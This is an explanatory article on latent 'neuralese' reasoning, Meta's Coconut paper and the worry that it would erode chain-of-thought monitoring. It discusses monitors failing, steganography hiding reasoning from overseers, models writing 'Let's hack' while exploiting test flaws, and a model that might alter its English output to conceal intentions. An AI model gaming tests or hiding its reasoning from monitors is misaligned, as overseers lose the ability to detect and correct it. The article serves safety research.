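# The worry that latent reasoning would replace readable chains of thought in AI models

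## Why reasoning models think in written words

Reasoning models are AI language models that write intermediate steps in ordinary language before answering. People and other programs can read those steps, and safety researchers use them to notice when a model is about to cheat or deceive. The worry is that competition will push developers towards models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read.

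The written steps make up for a limit in the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all leading language models. Nobody introduced them to make models safer.

### What one forward pass can do

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each vector, and a small network then transforms the result. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the last position's hidden state in the final layer to produce one new token. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again.

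Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the procedure in full. Stripped down, the hidden state at position *i* and layer *ℓ* is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

so each layer draws only on the layer directly beneath it, at the same position or earlier ones. Information moves up the stack and forward along the text. The only way for it to get from a late layer back to an early one is to leave the model as a token and come in again at the bottom. And the stack is the same height for a hard question as for an easy one.

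A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away 158 pencils and shares the rest equally among 5 classes. Working out how many pencils each class gets takes three operations, each of which depends on the one before: 17 × 24 = 408, then 408 − 158 = 250, then 250 ÷ 5 = 50. A small transformer might have just enough layers to do one of these operations per pass. By the time its top layer encodes 408, no layers remain for the subtraction. Moving on to the next position doesn't help by itself, because the new pass starts at the bottom layer, and the lower layers cannot access the previous position's top-layer hidden state.

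If the model writes "408", that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, which can use all the layers to subtract 158. That pass produces "250", and a third produces "50". (Real models can do more than one operation per pass, and may split a number into several tokens, but the number of operations per pass is still limited.) The text a model writes for itself like this is its chain of thought, or CoT. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares it to working memory, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies how much reasoning a model can do without it.

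The text has to contain the intermediate results. An older experiment suggests that extra passes through the model are not enough on their own: when researchers had a model write a row of dots as long as its working would have been, it did no better than when it answered at once. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that finding with a theorem about Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can, so long as its vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the values that the next gate needs, a small network inside the transformer applies the gate, and writing down the result lets the next step start again from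 the first layer.

Without writing, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. Circuits in that class cannot even determine whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones. If the precision may grow slowly with the input, the limit rises to a larger class, TC⁰, and the case for writing then depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe this, but the question was still open when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in August 2026. A little writing doesn't raise the limit in either case. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) conclude that the number of written steps may have to grow in proportion to the input. They also warn that such theorems show what a model could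 compute with some setting of its weights, but not that training will find that setting.

In small cases, training does teach models to use written steps. Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a sequence of reorderings of five objects. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. With written steps, they solved the task. The models that wrote also had more to learn from, because their training data included the intermediate results. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same results without being able to read them back. It did far worse than the models that wrote.

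Something similar happens with school arithmetic. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave 800 word problems to Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, and sorted the problems by how many calculations each one needs.

| Calculations needed | Problems | Correct, answering directly | Correct, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 54% | 95% |
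| 4–6 | 294 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7% | 93% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, with one right answer against 13, so the drop between the second and third rows deserves more weight. Kurtulush also concedes that a model that writes more computes more, and that the experiment cannot separate the two effects. On two multiple-choice tests that rely on recall, written steps added between zero and five percentage points across three models, about what one would expect if the models could already answer those questions in a single pass. How much a model can solve without written steps also depends on the model. Answering directly, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen solved 23% of the arithmetic problems and the 32-billion-parameter one solved 40%.

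### From a prompting trick to o1

Users benefited from written reasoning before developers trained models to produce it. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the idea to a May 2022 paper showing that a model reasons better if the prompt tells it to think step by step. The model still worked through problems in whatever ways it had picked up from human text.

OpenAI changed that with o1, which it announced on 12 September 2024. The company trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the result, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. o1 got better at breaking problems into simpler steps, catching its own mistakes and dropping an approach that was failing. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average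 on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time to think.

The reasoning trace interested safety researchers because of how this kind of training assigns reward. As Korbak and colleagues describe it, the score depends on the final answer, and the reasoning counts only insofar as it leads there. A model's answers to users are under constant pressure to look helpful and harmless, but its reasoning is under much less. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written that they intended to do so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

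Because of the serial bottleneck, a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into text if a harmful plan takes a long run of dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in this argument. Some dangerous acts may not need much reasoning, and although the architecture forces information through the tokens, the tokens need not mean what they appear to mean. Models write their working in readable English (or Chinese) because they first learned to write from vast amounts of human text.

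When OpenAI announced o1, it wrote that the chain of thought would let it "read the mind" of the model if the chain was "faithful and legible". For that reason, it said it would not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain. It also decided to hide the raw text from users and show them a summary written by the model, partly to protect its competitive position. Yet in the same announcement, OpenAI credited some of o1's better safety scores to "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". This is hard to reconcile with not training policy compliance onto the chain, and OpenAI did not explain there how the two fit together.

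### Legible, faithful, monitorable

"Faithful and legible" names two properties that can come apart, and neither one guarantees that a monitor will catch anything.

Legibility is how well a reader can understand the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4. They take the reader to be the person who asked the question, so a chain of thought that switches to another language loses marks. A confused or wrong chain can still get full marks if that person can follow it. They separately score coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, five reasoning models from 2025 all scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. The models had solved these problems correctly, and the problems were chosen to be hard enough to need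 written working. The test gave the models no incentive to hide anything.

A perfectly legible chain of thought may have little to do with how the model got its answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition they take from earlier work. Since nobody can fully interpret that process, they test faithfulness indirectly, by cutting the chain short or adding mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same, the model had probably already reached it without relying on the written reasoning. Results vary widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from about 40% to 90%, and how a model was trained predicted its score better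 than its size did.

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour monitorable for a given kind of monitor if that monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline would. An expert can therefore detect a behaviour from a chain that is useless to a weak program.

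They back this up with a test in which models looked for security holes in code. A jury of three OpenAI models was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury chose the right label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted a claim that stray null characters would make a program overflow its memory. A human expert saw at once that this could not happen, because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. The jury failed even though there was weak evidence that the reasoning was faithful to the model's computation. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with spotting a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed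 random signals, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

Their other experiment had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the written reasoning was faithful, or even that it helped the monitor.

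Monitorability is what matters for catching misbehaviour. A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still reveal a model's plan. But a monitor that reads the chain can't work without text, so researchers worry that the text could disappear altogether.

### The origin of "neuralese"

"Neuralese", the informal name for what would replace readable chains of thought, is older than reasoning models. It comes from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, which used it for the artificial language that agents develop when they learn to cooperate by sending each other messages. In one of the paper's games, two cars have to cross an intersection without colliding, and neither can see the other. The agents controlling them may exchange vectors of numbers, and training shapes the messages in whatever way gets both cars across. An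 observer who looks at the vectors cannot tell whether the agents are sending coordinates at every step or just announcing when they enter and leave the intersection.

They also tried to translate the vectors. They had no bilingual texts to learn from, so they compared messages by their effect on a listener. A car that receives a vector can combine it with what it sees for itself to get a probability distribution over the other car's position. A phrase from human players of the same game gives another such distribution. The best translation of a vector is the phrase whose distribution is closest to the vector's, on average over the situations in which the vector is used.

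In 2017, "neuralese" meant messages between two agents. By September 2026, when Hashim (2026) wrote *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, it mostly meant reasoning that a single model does "in its head", in a form that people cannot reliably follow. This appeals to developers because plain English is a slow way to pass information from one step to the next. It also looks harder to translate than messages between agents. The Berkeley method could check a message against the position of a car, but a half-finished step in a proof has nothing so convenient to check against. In December 2024, Meta's Coconut paper showed a small language model reasoning this way, using its hidden states in place of written words.

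## Meta's Coconut paper, December 2024

Shibo Hao, a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, developed Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") with colleagues during an internship at Meta, and the team released its paper on 9 December 2024. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) argues that words are a wasteful medium for reasoning. It says that most tokens in a chain of thought only make it read fluently, while a few require difficult planning, yet a model spends nearly the same amount of computing on each. It also cites brain imaging studies in which the human language network stays mostly inactive while people reason. The computing argument is stronger, because the brain studies offer only an analogy.

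### Feeding the hidden state back

Hao's team worked with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. At the end of each forward pass, GPT-2 produces a final hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers. Normally it converts this vector into a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, picks one token, and feeds only that token back into the bottom layer. The chosen token carries less than 16 bits of information. The vector can hold thousands of bits, though a model may not be able to use all of that capacity.

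Coconut skips the token. It takes the final hidden state and feeds it straight back in as the input for the next position, where the vector for a token would normally go. Hao and colleagues call a hidden state used in this way a continuous thought, because its numbers can take any value, whereas tokens come from a fixed list. Suppose that *e(x)* is the input vector for token *x*, that *h* with a subscript is the final hidden state at that position, and that latent reasoning starts after position *i*. The inputs up to position *t* are then

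$$E_t = [\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\,]$$

Information can now return from the top layer to the bottom without becoming a token, and each continuous thought gives the model another pass through all 12 of GPT-2's layers. In the problem about the boxes of pencils, the first pass might end with a vector that encodes 408. The next pass could start from that vector and subtract 158, without the model writing either number.

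The model alternates between two modes. In language mode it reads and writes tokens as usual, and in latent mode it passes hidden states to itself. One special marker in the text opens latent mode and another closes it. The team put the opening marker directly after the question. To place the closing marker, they tried both training a small classifier to stop the reasoning and giving every question the same number of continuous thoughts. The two methods worked about equally well, so they chose the fixed number for simplicity. However, Hao said in Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* that a model should ideally decide for itself when it has finished reasoning.

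### Replacing the written steps in stages

GPT-2 had never received its own hidden states as input, so the team had to train it to use them. Nobody has examples of good continuous thoughts to train on. The team therefore started from written solutions and took the words away a step at a time, a schedule they adapted from an earlier method called iCoT. With one continuous thought per written step, the pencil problem would go through these stages:

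| Stage | What stands between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Initial | 17 × 24 = 408; 408 − 158 = 250; 250 ÷ 5 = 50 |
| 1 | *thought*; 408 − 158 = 250; 250 ÷ 5 = 50 |
| 2 | *thought*; *thought*; 250 ÷ 5 = 50 |
| 3 | *thought*; *thought*; *thought* |

Training scores the model only on the text after the continuous thoughts. At stage 1, the model has to write "408 − 158 = 250" without the written step that produced 408, so training pushes the continuous thought towards whatever helps the model do that. The thought might encode 408 or something else that is useful later. Hao and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage, since the model may find a better way to represent a step than the original words. It also means that nobody can assume the second thought represents the second step.

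Training can shape the thoughts indirectly like this because a small change in the model's weights slightly changes each thought, and therefore the score. This lets the training algorithm trace an error in the final text back through all the thoughts that led to it. If the model picked a token at each step, the algorithm couldn't trace the error back through those choices, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen token unchanged.

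Training with Coconut is slower than training on written solutions. A written solution is available in full from the start, so the model can process all its positions in parallel in one forward pass. With Coconut, the input for the second thought is the output of the first, which doesn't exist until the first pass has finished. An example with *n* continuous thoughts therefore needs *n* passes in sequence to produce them and one more to process the remaining text. Coconut's main tests used six thoughts, which take seven passes. Storing intermediate results avoids reprocessing the question each time, but each pass still can't start until the previous one finishes.

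Seven passes are affordable for a small model. A thousand continuous thoughts would need 1,001 passes in sequence for each training example, while a written solution of a thousand tokens needs one. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes the same problem: for methods that trace errors back through a sequence of latent steps, training time grows in proportion to the number of steps. (The gap is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its written reasoning one token at a time anyway.)

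### Results on three tests

The team trained a separate GPT-2 for each of three tests. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. In one, John's grass grows half an inch a month, he has it cut to two inches whenever it reaches four, and each cut costs $100; the model has to work out how much he pays per year. In ProntoQA, the model gets a list of rules about invented categories ("Each yumpus is a lorpus") and has to decide whether a statement that depends on a chain of them is true.

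ProsQA, which the team created for the paper, also uses invented categories, but the model has to find its own route through a larger network of them. A typical question asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The average problem has 23 nodes (people and categories) and 36 links between them, many of which don't help reach the answer. The shortest route to the answer takes about four steps on average.

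For comparison, the team trained one copy of GPT-2 to write out its steps and another to answer directly. The table gives each model's accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The counts for Coconut include its six continuous thoughts.

| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) | 16.5% (2.2) |
| ProntoQA | 98.8% (92.5) | 99.8% (9.0) | 93.8% (3.0) |
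| ProsQA | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |

Coconut scored almost nine percentage points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, but it solved twice as many problems as the model that answered directly and used a third as many tokens as written reasoning. On ProsQA it scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning. The two were nearly tied on ProntoQA, where the one-point difference amounts to about eight of the 800 test questions. Coconut was faster on all three. On one Nvidia A100 chip, it took an average of 0.09 seconds per GSM8K problem, against 0.26 for written reasoning, and 0.11 seconds per ProntoQA problem, against 0.85.

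In the paper's control experiments, nearly all of the gain on ProsQA came from the staged training, and feeding hidden states back added very little. One control model kept the staged training but replaced the removed steps with special "pause" tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in without feeding any hidden state back. It scored 96.6%. Another had the same training with nothing in place of the removed steps, and it scored 95.5%. A model that had continuous thoughts but skipped the staged training scored 76.1%, about the same as no reasoning. Hao and colleagues accept part of this, writing that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two tests with invented categories.

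On GSM8K, however, Coconut did better than the other models trained on similar schedules. When Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained the models for *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Coconut solved 35.7% of the problems and the version with pause tokens solved 26.4%. So the feedback seems to ease the serial limit of a single forward pass. But written reasoning still did better than Coconut on this test, where continuous thoughts showed their clearest benefit.

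Accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily as the team went from zero to one to two continuous thoughts per written step, which they took as a sign that longer chains might solve harder problems. With three per step, accuracy fell slightly and varied more, because the error rose sharply during training when a new stage added three thoughts at once. They suggested adding the thoughts one at a time. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* found no benefit from larger numbers. Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% with anywhere from 6 to 21 thoughts in total. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, kept improving as it got more time to think.

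### Can one thought hold several steps?

Hao and colleagues also argued that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once and drop the bad ones later, a claim that drew more interest than Coconut's savings in tokens. A written step commits the model to one option. If it writes "Alex is a lempus" and that turns out to be a dead end, it has to notice and go back. They compared reasoning with continuous thoughts to breadth-first search, a standard method that checks everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on.

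The paper's main example is a ProsQA problem about Alex, who belongs to four categories (lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus). Each of these may lead to others, and the model has to find the route to "bompus". The GPT-2 trained on written reasoning reached a dead end and then invented a rule, "Every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut could also reason partly in continuous thoughts and write out the rest. It followed a route to the wrong category when it had one continuous thought before writing, but found the right one when it had two.

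To see what the thoughts contained, the team closed latent mode early and made the model continue in words. At that point it writes a sentence of the form "Every A is a B", and the probability it gives to each name in the place of A shows which branches it still favours. (A name can take several tokens, so the team multiplied their probabilities.) After one continuous thought, the four categories that Alex belongs to had these values:

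| Category | Probability after one thought |
|---|---|
| lempus | 0.33 |
| grimpus | 0.32 |
| zhorpus | 0.16 |
| sterpus | 0.01 |

The model had given "sterpus" almost no probability but had not clearly favored any of the other three. After the second thought, it gave most of the probability to "rorpus", a category one step further on.

"Sterpus" is easy to rule out because nothing follows from it, so it cannot lead to "bompus". Across the test set, the model separated right from wrong options well when they were close to the end of a route, and less well when they were further away. Hao and colleagues conclude that delaying the choice helps, since after another step or two the options are nearer to an end and easier to judge. They also compared the probability of the model's top option with the combined probability of its top two and top three. The second and third options added a good deal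 after one thought but less after two, as one would expect if the model were narrowing its search.

The Coconut paper found a similar mixture in arithmetic. In a GSM8K problem whose solution is 3 × 3 × 60, the tokens closest to the first continuous thought included both "180" and "9", which are the possible results of the first multiplication, depending on which pair of numbers the model starts with.

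None of this establishes that the model was searching. Any language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one, and often several reasonable options get substantial probability. The values for "lempus" and "grimpus" could be ordinary uncertainty. In a real search, the model would have to carry the options forward and use them in the next step, and the probabilities alone don't show that it did. The case for search is also weakened by the Coconut model's performance without continuous thoughts. When the team made it write out every step, it still beat the model trained on written reasoning. The team suggests that hiding the early steps during training had taught it to look further ahead. If so, some of its planning skill came from the training and is also present in language mode.

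The idea does work in theory. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, a later paper that shares several authors with the first, studied a simplified version of ProsQA in which a model has to decide which of two nodes in a network it can reach from a given start. They proved that a transformer with only two layers can solve this in *D* continuous thoughts, where *D* is the longest distance between two connected nodes. In their construction, the thought after *c* steps is

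$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where *V* with the subscript *c* is the set of nodes that the model can reach in at most *c* steps, and each *u* is the vector for one node. The thought is thus a sum of all the places the search has got to so far. In the next pass, attention picks out every link that starts at any node in the sum, and the model adds the nodes at the other ends. After *D* passes the sum contains everything within reach, and the model checks which of the two candidates is in it. For Alex, the first thought would contain all four of his categories with equal weight, including the useless "sterpus". (Coconut's actual values were far from equal, which Hao and colleagues read as a sign that it was giving priority to the promising branches.)

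A written chain of thought has to name one node at a time. The best method known for written reasoning in a fixed-depth transformer takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has ruled out a faster written method, so they have not proved that continuous thoughts are necessary. In their experiments, a two-layer model trained with continuous thoughts beat a 12-layer model that wrote its steps.

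But a proof that some transformer can search this way doesn't show that Coconut did. Aswal and colleagues found the same search-like pattern in a model with pause tokens and no feedback. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed the continuous thoughts from a GPT-2 trained with Coconut's method, and it still scored 99.0% on ProsQA, the same as before. They did find signs of several options held at once in small models that had used continuous thoughts from the start of training. The claim of breadth-first search therefore has some support for models trained that way, but very little for a pretrained GPT-2 that learned to use continuous thoughts afterwards, which is the kind of model the Coconut paper studied.

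### From GPT-2 to larger models

Hao and colleagues revised their paper in November 2025, before either of those tests came out. They kept the method the same but gave the search claim more prominence. The first version reported the results on all three tests and then analysed how the model handled ProsQA. In the revision, the analysis comes first, under the heading "Continuous Space Enables Latent Tree Search". They call it a "proof of concept" and also cite the theory by Zhu and colleagues in support.

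The largest model in the first version was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Reviewers objected that this model was too old and small, according to *COCONUT Summary*, a set of notes on the paper and its reviews. The researchers replied with results for two of Meta's Llama models. Continuous thoughts raised accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% in the model with 3 billion parameters, and from 42.2% to 43.6% in the one with 8 billion. The writer of the notes complains that the reply didn't name the test. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts had doubled GPT-2's score. The gain shrinks as one would expect if larger models can already do more of the reasoning in a single pass, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The reply compared Coconut only with direct answers, so it didn't show whether latent reasoning could catch up with written reasoning in a larger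 model.

Coconut also needed written solutions to learn from, and it learned one type of problem at a time. Reasoning models such as o1 learn without worked solutions to copy, and they may write thousands of tokens on one problem. The Coconut paper has no experiment with reinforcement learning, and its results with six continuous thoughts give little evidence of what would happen with thousands. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) reports that several details of Coconut's training procedure affect the results and calls its performance "highly fragile".

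Hao and colleagues hoped that larger models would do better if they used continuous thoughts from the start of their training. Hao told Quanta Magazine that this might have helped on GSM8K too, since GPT-2 had learned to work with words long before it was trained to use continuous thoughts. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who wasn't involved in the work, was more cautious. He pointed out that models learn their patterns of reasoning from text, and that a continuous space also allows many patterns that aren't useful. Hao didn't expect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to switch soon, because they would have to re-engineer systems they had already invested heavily in. People concerned about safety were still worried, and by January 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum was discussing the paper under the title *worries about latent reasoning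 in llms*.

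## First reactions among safety researchers, December 2024 to spring 2025

Well before Meta published the Coconut paper, some safety researchers doubted that readable reasoning would last. The earliest warnings came before reasoning models existed.

### Warnings before Coconut

In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Fabien Roger (2023) asked whether the first AI systems able to do all intellectual work would think in text that people could at least partly read. Assuming such systems arrived before 2030, Roger gave about a 20% chance that three conditions would all hold: language models would be at the core of the systems, a single forward pass would be too short to work out an effective plan to defeat humanity, and the models would do their hard reasoning in English or another language with plenty of human text to learn from. The remaining 80% covers every case in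 which at least one condition fails, so it isn't an estimate of how likely latent reasoning was.

The claim about the forward pass comes from counting sequential steps. A transformer takes roughly one step per layer, and Roger expected models with much more than 2,000 layers to be too expensive to train before 2030. A human neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so someone who spends a few minutes on a deceptive plan takes more than 100,000 sequential steps. A model can exceed its limit by writing. Even if only one token in ten is useful, writing 4,000 tokens gives it 400 times as many steps as reading 4,000. The comparison with the brain is loose, and Roger conceded that a neural network might need far fewer steps than a person.

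Roger also expected text to work better than a direct channel of vectors, because choosing a token makes the model keep what matters and drop the noise. Text also resembles the model's training data, whereas the model would have to learn to use vectors from scratch, with very little reward along the way. Coconut's need for staged training fits this last point. But Roger thought reinforcement learning might be stronger than expected. Models could then develop their own language that worked better than English, or do without a written scratchpad altogether.

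Most of the research Roger proposed was about making sure the text could be trusted. One danger was steganography, in which a model hides information inside ordinary-looking sentences. Researchers could look for ways to detect it, or alter the model's text to disrupt any hidden code. They would also need software to pick out the important passages when thousands of copies of a model write to each other, because no person could read it all.

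Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that the training of OpenAI's o1 weakened the link between what the model writes and how it reaches its answer. When a user asked GPT-4 to think step by step, the model processed its own text much as it processed human writing, because nobody had trained it to prompt itself cleverly. o1's training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, which could include a private code. Demski quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that models trained properly in this way "cease to speak English in their chain of thought".

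In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe. He put language models with only light reinforcement learning, organised by outside software, first. Models trained to write long chains of thought came second if there were measures to keep those chains faithful, and third if there were not, in which case he expected the text to turn into a specialised jargon. Models that reason in neuralese came last. He predicted the opposite order for capability, and he expected companies to move "gleefully" from the safest towards the most capable. The comment was online by 14 November 2024, more than three weeks before the Coconut paper.

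Kokotajlo hoped that enough research on faithfulness could delay that move, perhaps until AI could do all intellectual work. He thought readable reasoning would let developers notice when their attempts to instil good goals had failed, and try again while they still could, but he didn't think it would make a model's goals good. One reader replied that enthusiasm alone wouldn't get companies to neuralese. The reader argued that when o1 backtracks, it chooses its next step using the sense of language it learned in pretraining, and that there is less data to train a replacement for more ambitious tasks.

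Kokotajlo's proposal for keeping written reasoning honest, "Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser", uses three models. The Shoggoth writes the reasoning, and the Face writes the answer that users see. Only the Face is trained to please users, so the Shoggoth has less incentive to hide anything. The Paraphraser rewords the reasoning before the Face reads it, to remove any code hidden in the wording.

In comments posted as abramdemski, Demski called the idea a great science experiment but a poor safety method for deployment. He argued that developers would have to promise not to train against deceptive reasoning, or the model would learn to hide it. If they then found deception, they could only discard the model, and Demski thought they would more likely make excuses for it. He added that the paraphraser would have to reword text very thoroughly and resist inputs designed to manipulate it. Even a perfect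 paraphraser could not handle continuous thoughts, because it needs text. Demski doubted that much of what researchers learned about faithful writing would carry over to models that reason purely in neuralese.

### The case for worry in January 2025

Caleb Biddulph was more hopeful in the discussion of o1. He thought faithful chains of thought might win out over neuralese if they proved useful soon enough, but that neuralese could easily win instead. On 20 January 2025, after Coconut came out, he posted *worries about latent reasoning in llms*. He feared that if companies adopted methods like Coconut, research on the faithfulness of written reasoning would become obsolete, and people trying to understand how a model reasons would have to start over.

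Biddulph was fairly cautious about the results, since Coconut had beaten written reasoning only on two toy tests, one of which Meta's team had invented. But he thought the toy tests might be a better guide to the future than school word problems, which usually have one obvious route to the answer. Research and advanced mathematics involve trying several routes and giving up on the bad ones. If continuous thoughts help a model keep several routes open, the advantage should be larger on this kind of work, which AI companies care about most.

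That argument holds only if continuous thoughts caused the gains on the toy tests. Biddulph questioned this in a footnote because the control model with pause tokens had done nearly as well. He called it an oversight that Hao and colleagues hadn't looked for signs of search in their control models too. Aswal and colleagues later found such signs there, so the footnote has held up better than the main text, which presents parallel search as something latent reasoning can do and written reasoning can't.

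Biddulph also argued, without relying on the experiments, that some thinking is hard to put into words. Most people can read a sentence with scrambled spelling but can't explain exactly how they do it. A mathematician looking for a proof may turn a shape around in their mind for minutes, and would struggle to do it all in sentences. A model that keeps its internal state from step to step might do this kind of work better, especially on tasks where the answer is easy to check and nobody needs to follow the reasoning. Biddulph compared the insistence on English to earlier attempts to build human knowledge into AI by hand, which had lost out to methods that learned from data. But he ended the argument with "Or maybe not", and he offered no evidence that language models face the same difficulty as the mathematician.

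Biddulph did not think Coconut was the worst case. Hao and colleagues had regretted that their method needed written human solutions, but he welcomed the requirement because learning from human steps might steer a model away from completely alien ways of thinking. A person could also stop Coconut partway and make it continue in English, as the researchers had done. But he warned that a model with something to hide could probably tell when it was writing English, and could change what it wrote.

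### What Biddulph proposed

The simplest proposal was that companies shouldn't use continuous thoughts. He thought they had commercial reasons to avoid them, since models that reason in English are easier to train, test and debug. He asked people at AI companies to argue against methods like Coconut wherever they could. But if continuous thoughts turned out to be much more efficient, he expected companies would find it hard to hold back while competitors switched.

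Governments could also encourage or require readable reasoning. Biddulph saw that a requirement would be hard to enforce. If a law only required models to explain their decisions, a company could train a latent reasoning model to produce plausible explanations, and inspectors would have trouble showing that the explanations were made up afterwards. He suggested that better measures of faithfulness would make regulation easier. He also thought a law would be easier to pass early, before companies had invested in latent reasoning and had a reason to oppose it.

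If companies switched anyway, researchers would have to interpret the vectors. He thought existing methods for studying a model's internals could probably be applied to continuous thoughts without much trouble, and that someone might design a more readable version of Coconut. He was reluctant to design one himself, because a slightly more readable version might persuade a company to adopt a method it would otherwise have avoided, and because the work would be unnecessary if companies never switched.

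### Objections and replies

Biddulph also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where one reader suggested that neuralese might make models easier to interpret. The reader argued that a model that could pass its hidden states back to the start might need fewer layers, and a smaller model would have fewer hidden parts to explain. Biddulph doubted models would shrink much, and he didn't think size was the main obstacle to understanding their internals.

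The same reader pointed out that ordinary models already do something like neuralese reasoning within a forward pass, up to the limit of their depth. Biddulph wondered whether they could get around that limit by writing filler, such as a row of dots. The reader explained that they couldn't, because each position can build only on results from the layer below. In a two-layer model, the chain of dependent steps therefore ends at the second dot. The objection is correct about ordinary models, but it doesn't resolve the worry about Coconut, which removes the limit.

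By the end of the exchange, the reader had partly conceded. Having to produce words at every step pushes a model towards concepts that people understand. A model without that pressure might be smaller, but partly because it would lack the machinery that turns its thoughts into language.

Other readers doubted that latent reasoning would work at all. One called it an obvious idea that nobody had got convincing results from, and took the Coconut paper as evidence against it. Another had looked for a successful replication and found none, though Aswal and colleagues have since retrained Coconut and got a similar score on school mathematics. The broader doubt was reasonable because the method had been shown to work only on GPT-2.

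Another commenter, who disclosed working with people who had started on similar methods before Meta, questioned the appeal for restraint. The commenter argued that people who avoid a technique because it seems dangerous are too few and too poorly coordinated to change what the industry does, and would do better to push for limits on computing power. A few months later, the commenter had moved closer to Biddulph's view. Given so much uncertainty, their advice was now at least not to "shoot yourself in the foot first" by developing neuralese because of a complicated argument about collective action.

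In a separate LessWrong thread, a reader who wasn't worried wrote that it should always be possible to translate latent reasoning into words. The translation might leave things out, but so do existing chains of thought, and people could ask for more detail. Someone asked in reply how to translate the rotation of several shapes at once, and added that ordinary models already compute in hidden states during every forward pass, which nobody can fully translate either. A third person suggested that a model able to generate images could draw the shapes turning. That would avoid the need for words, but it wouldn't show that the picture matched the computation, because a model could draw a misleading picture just as it can write a misleading explanation.

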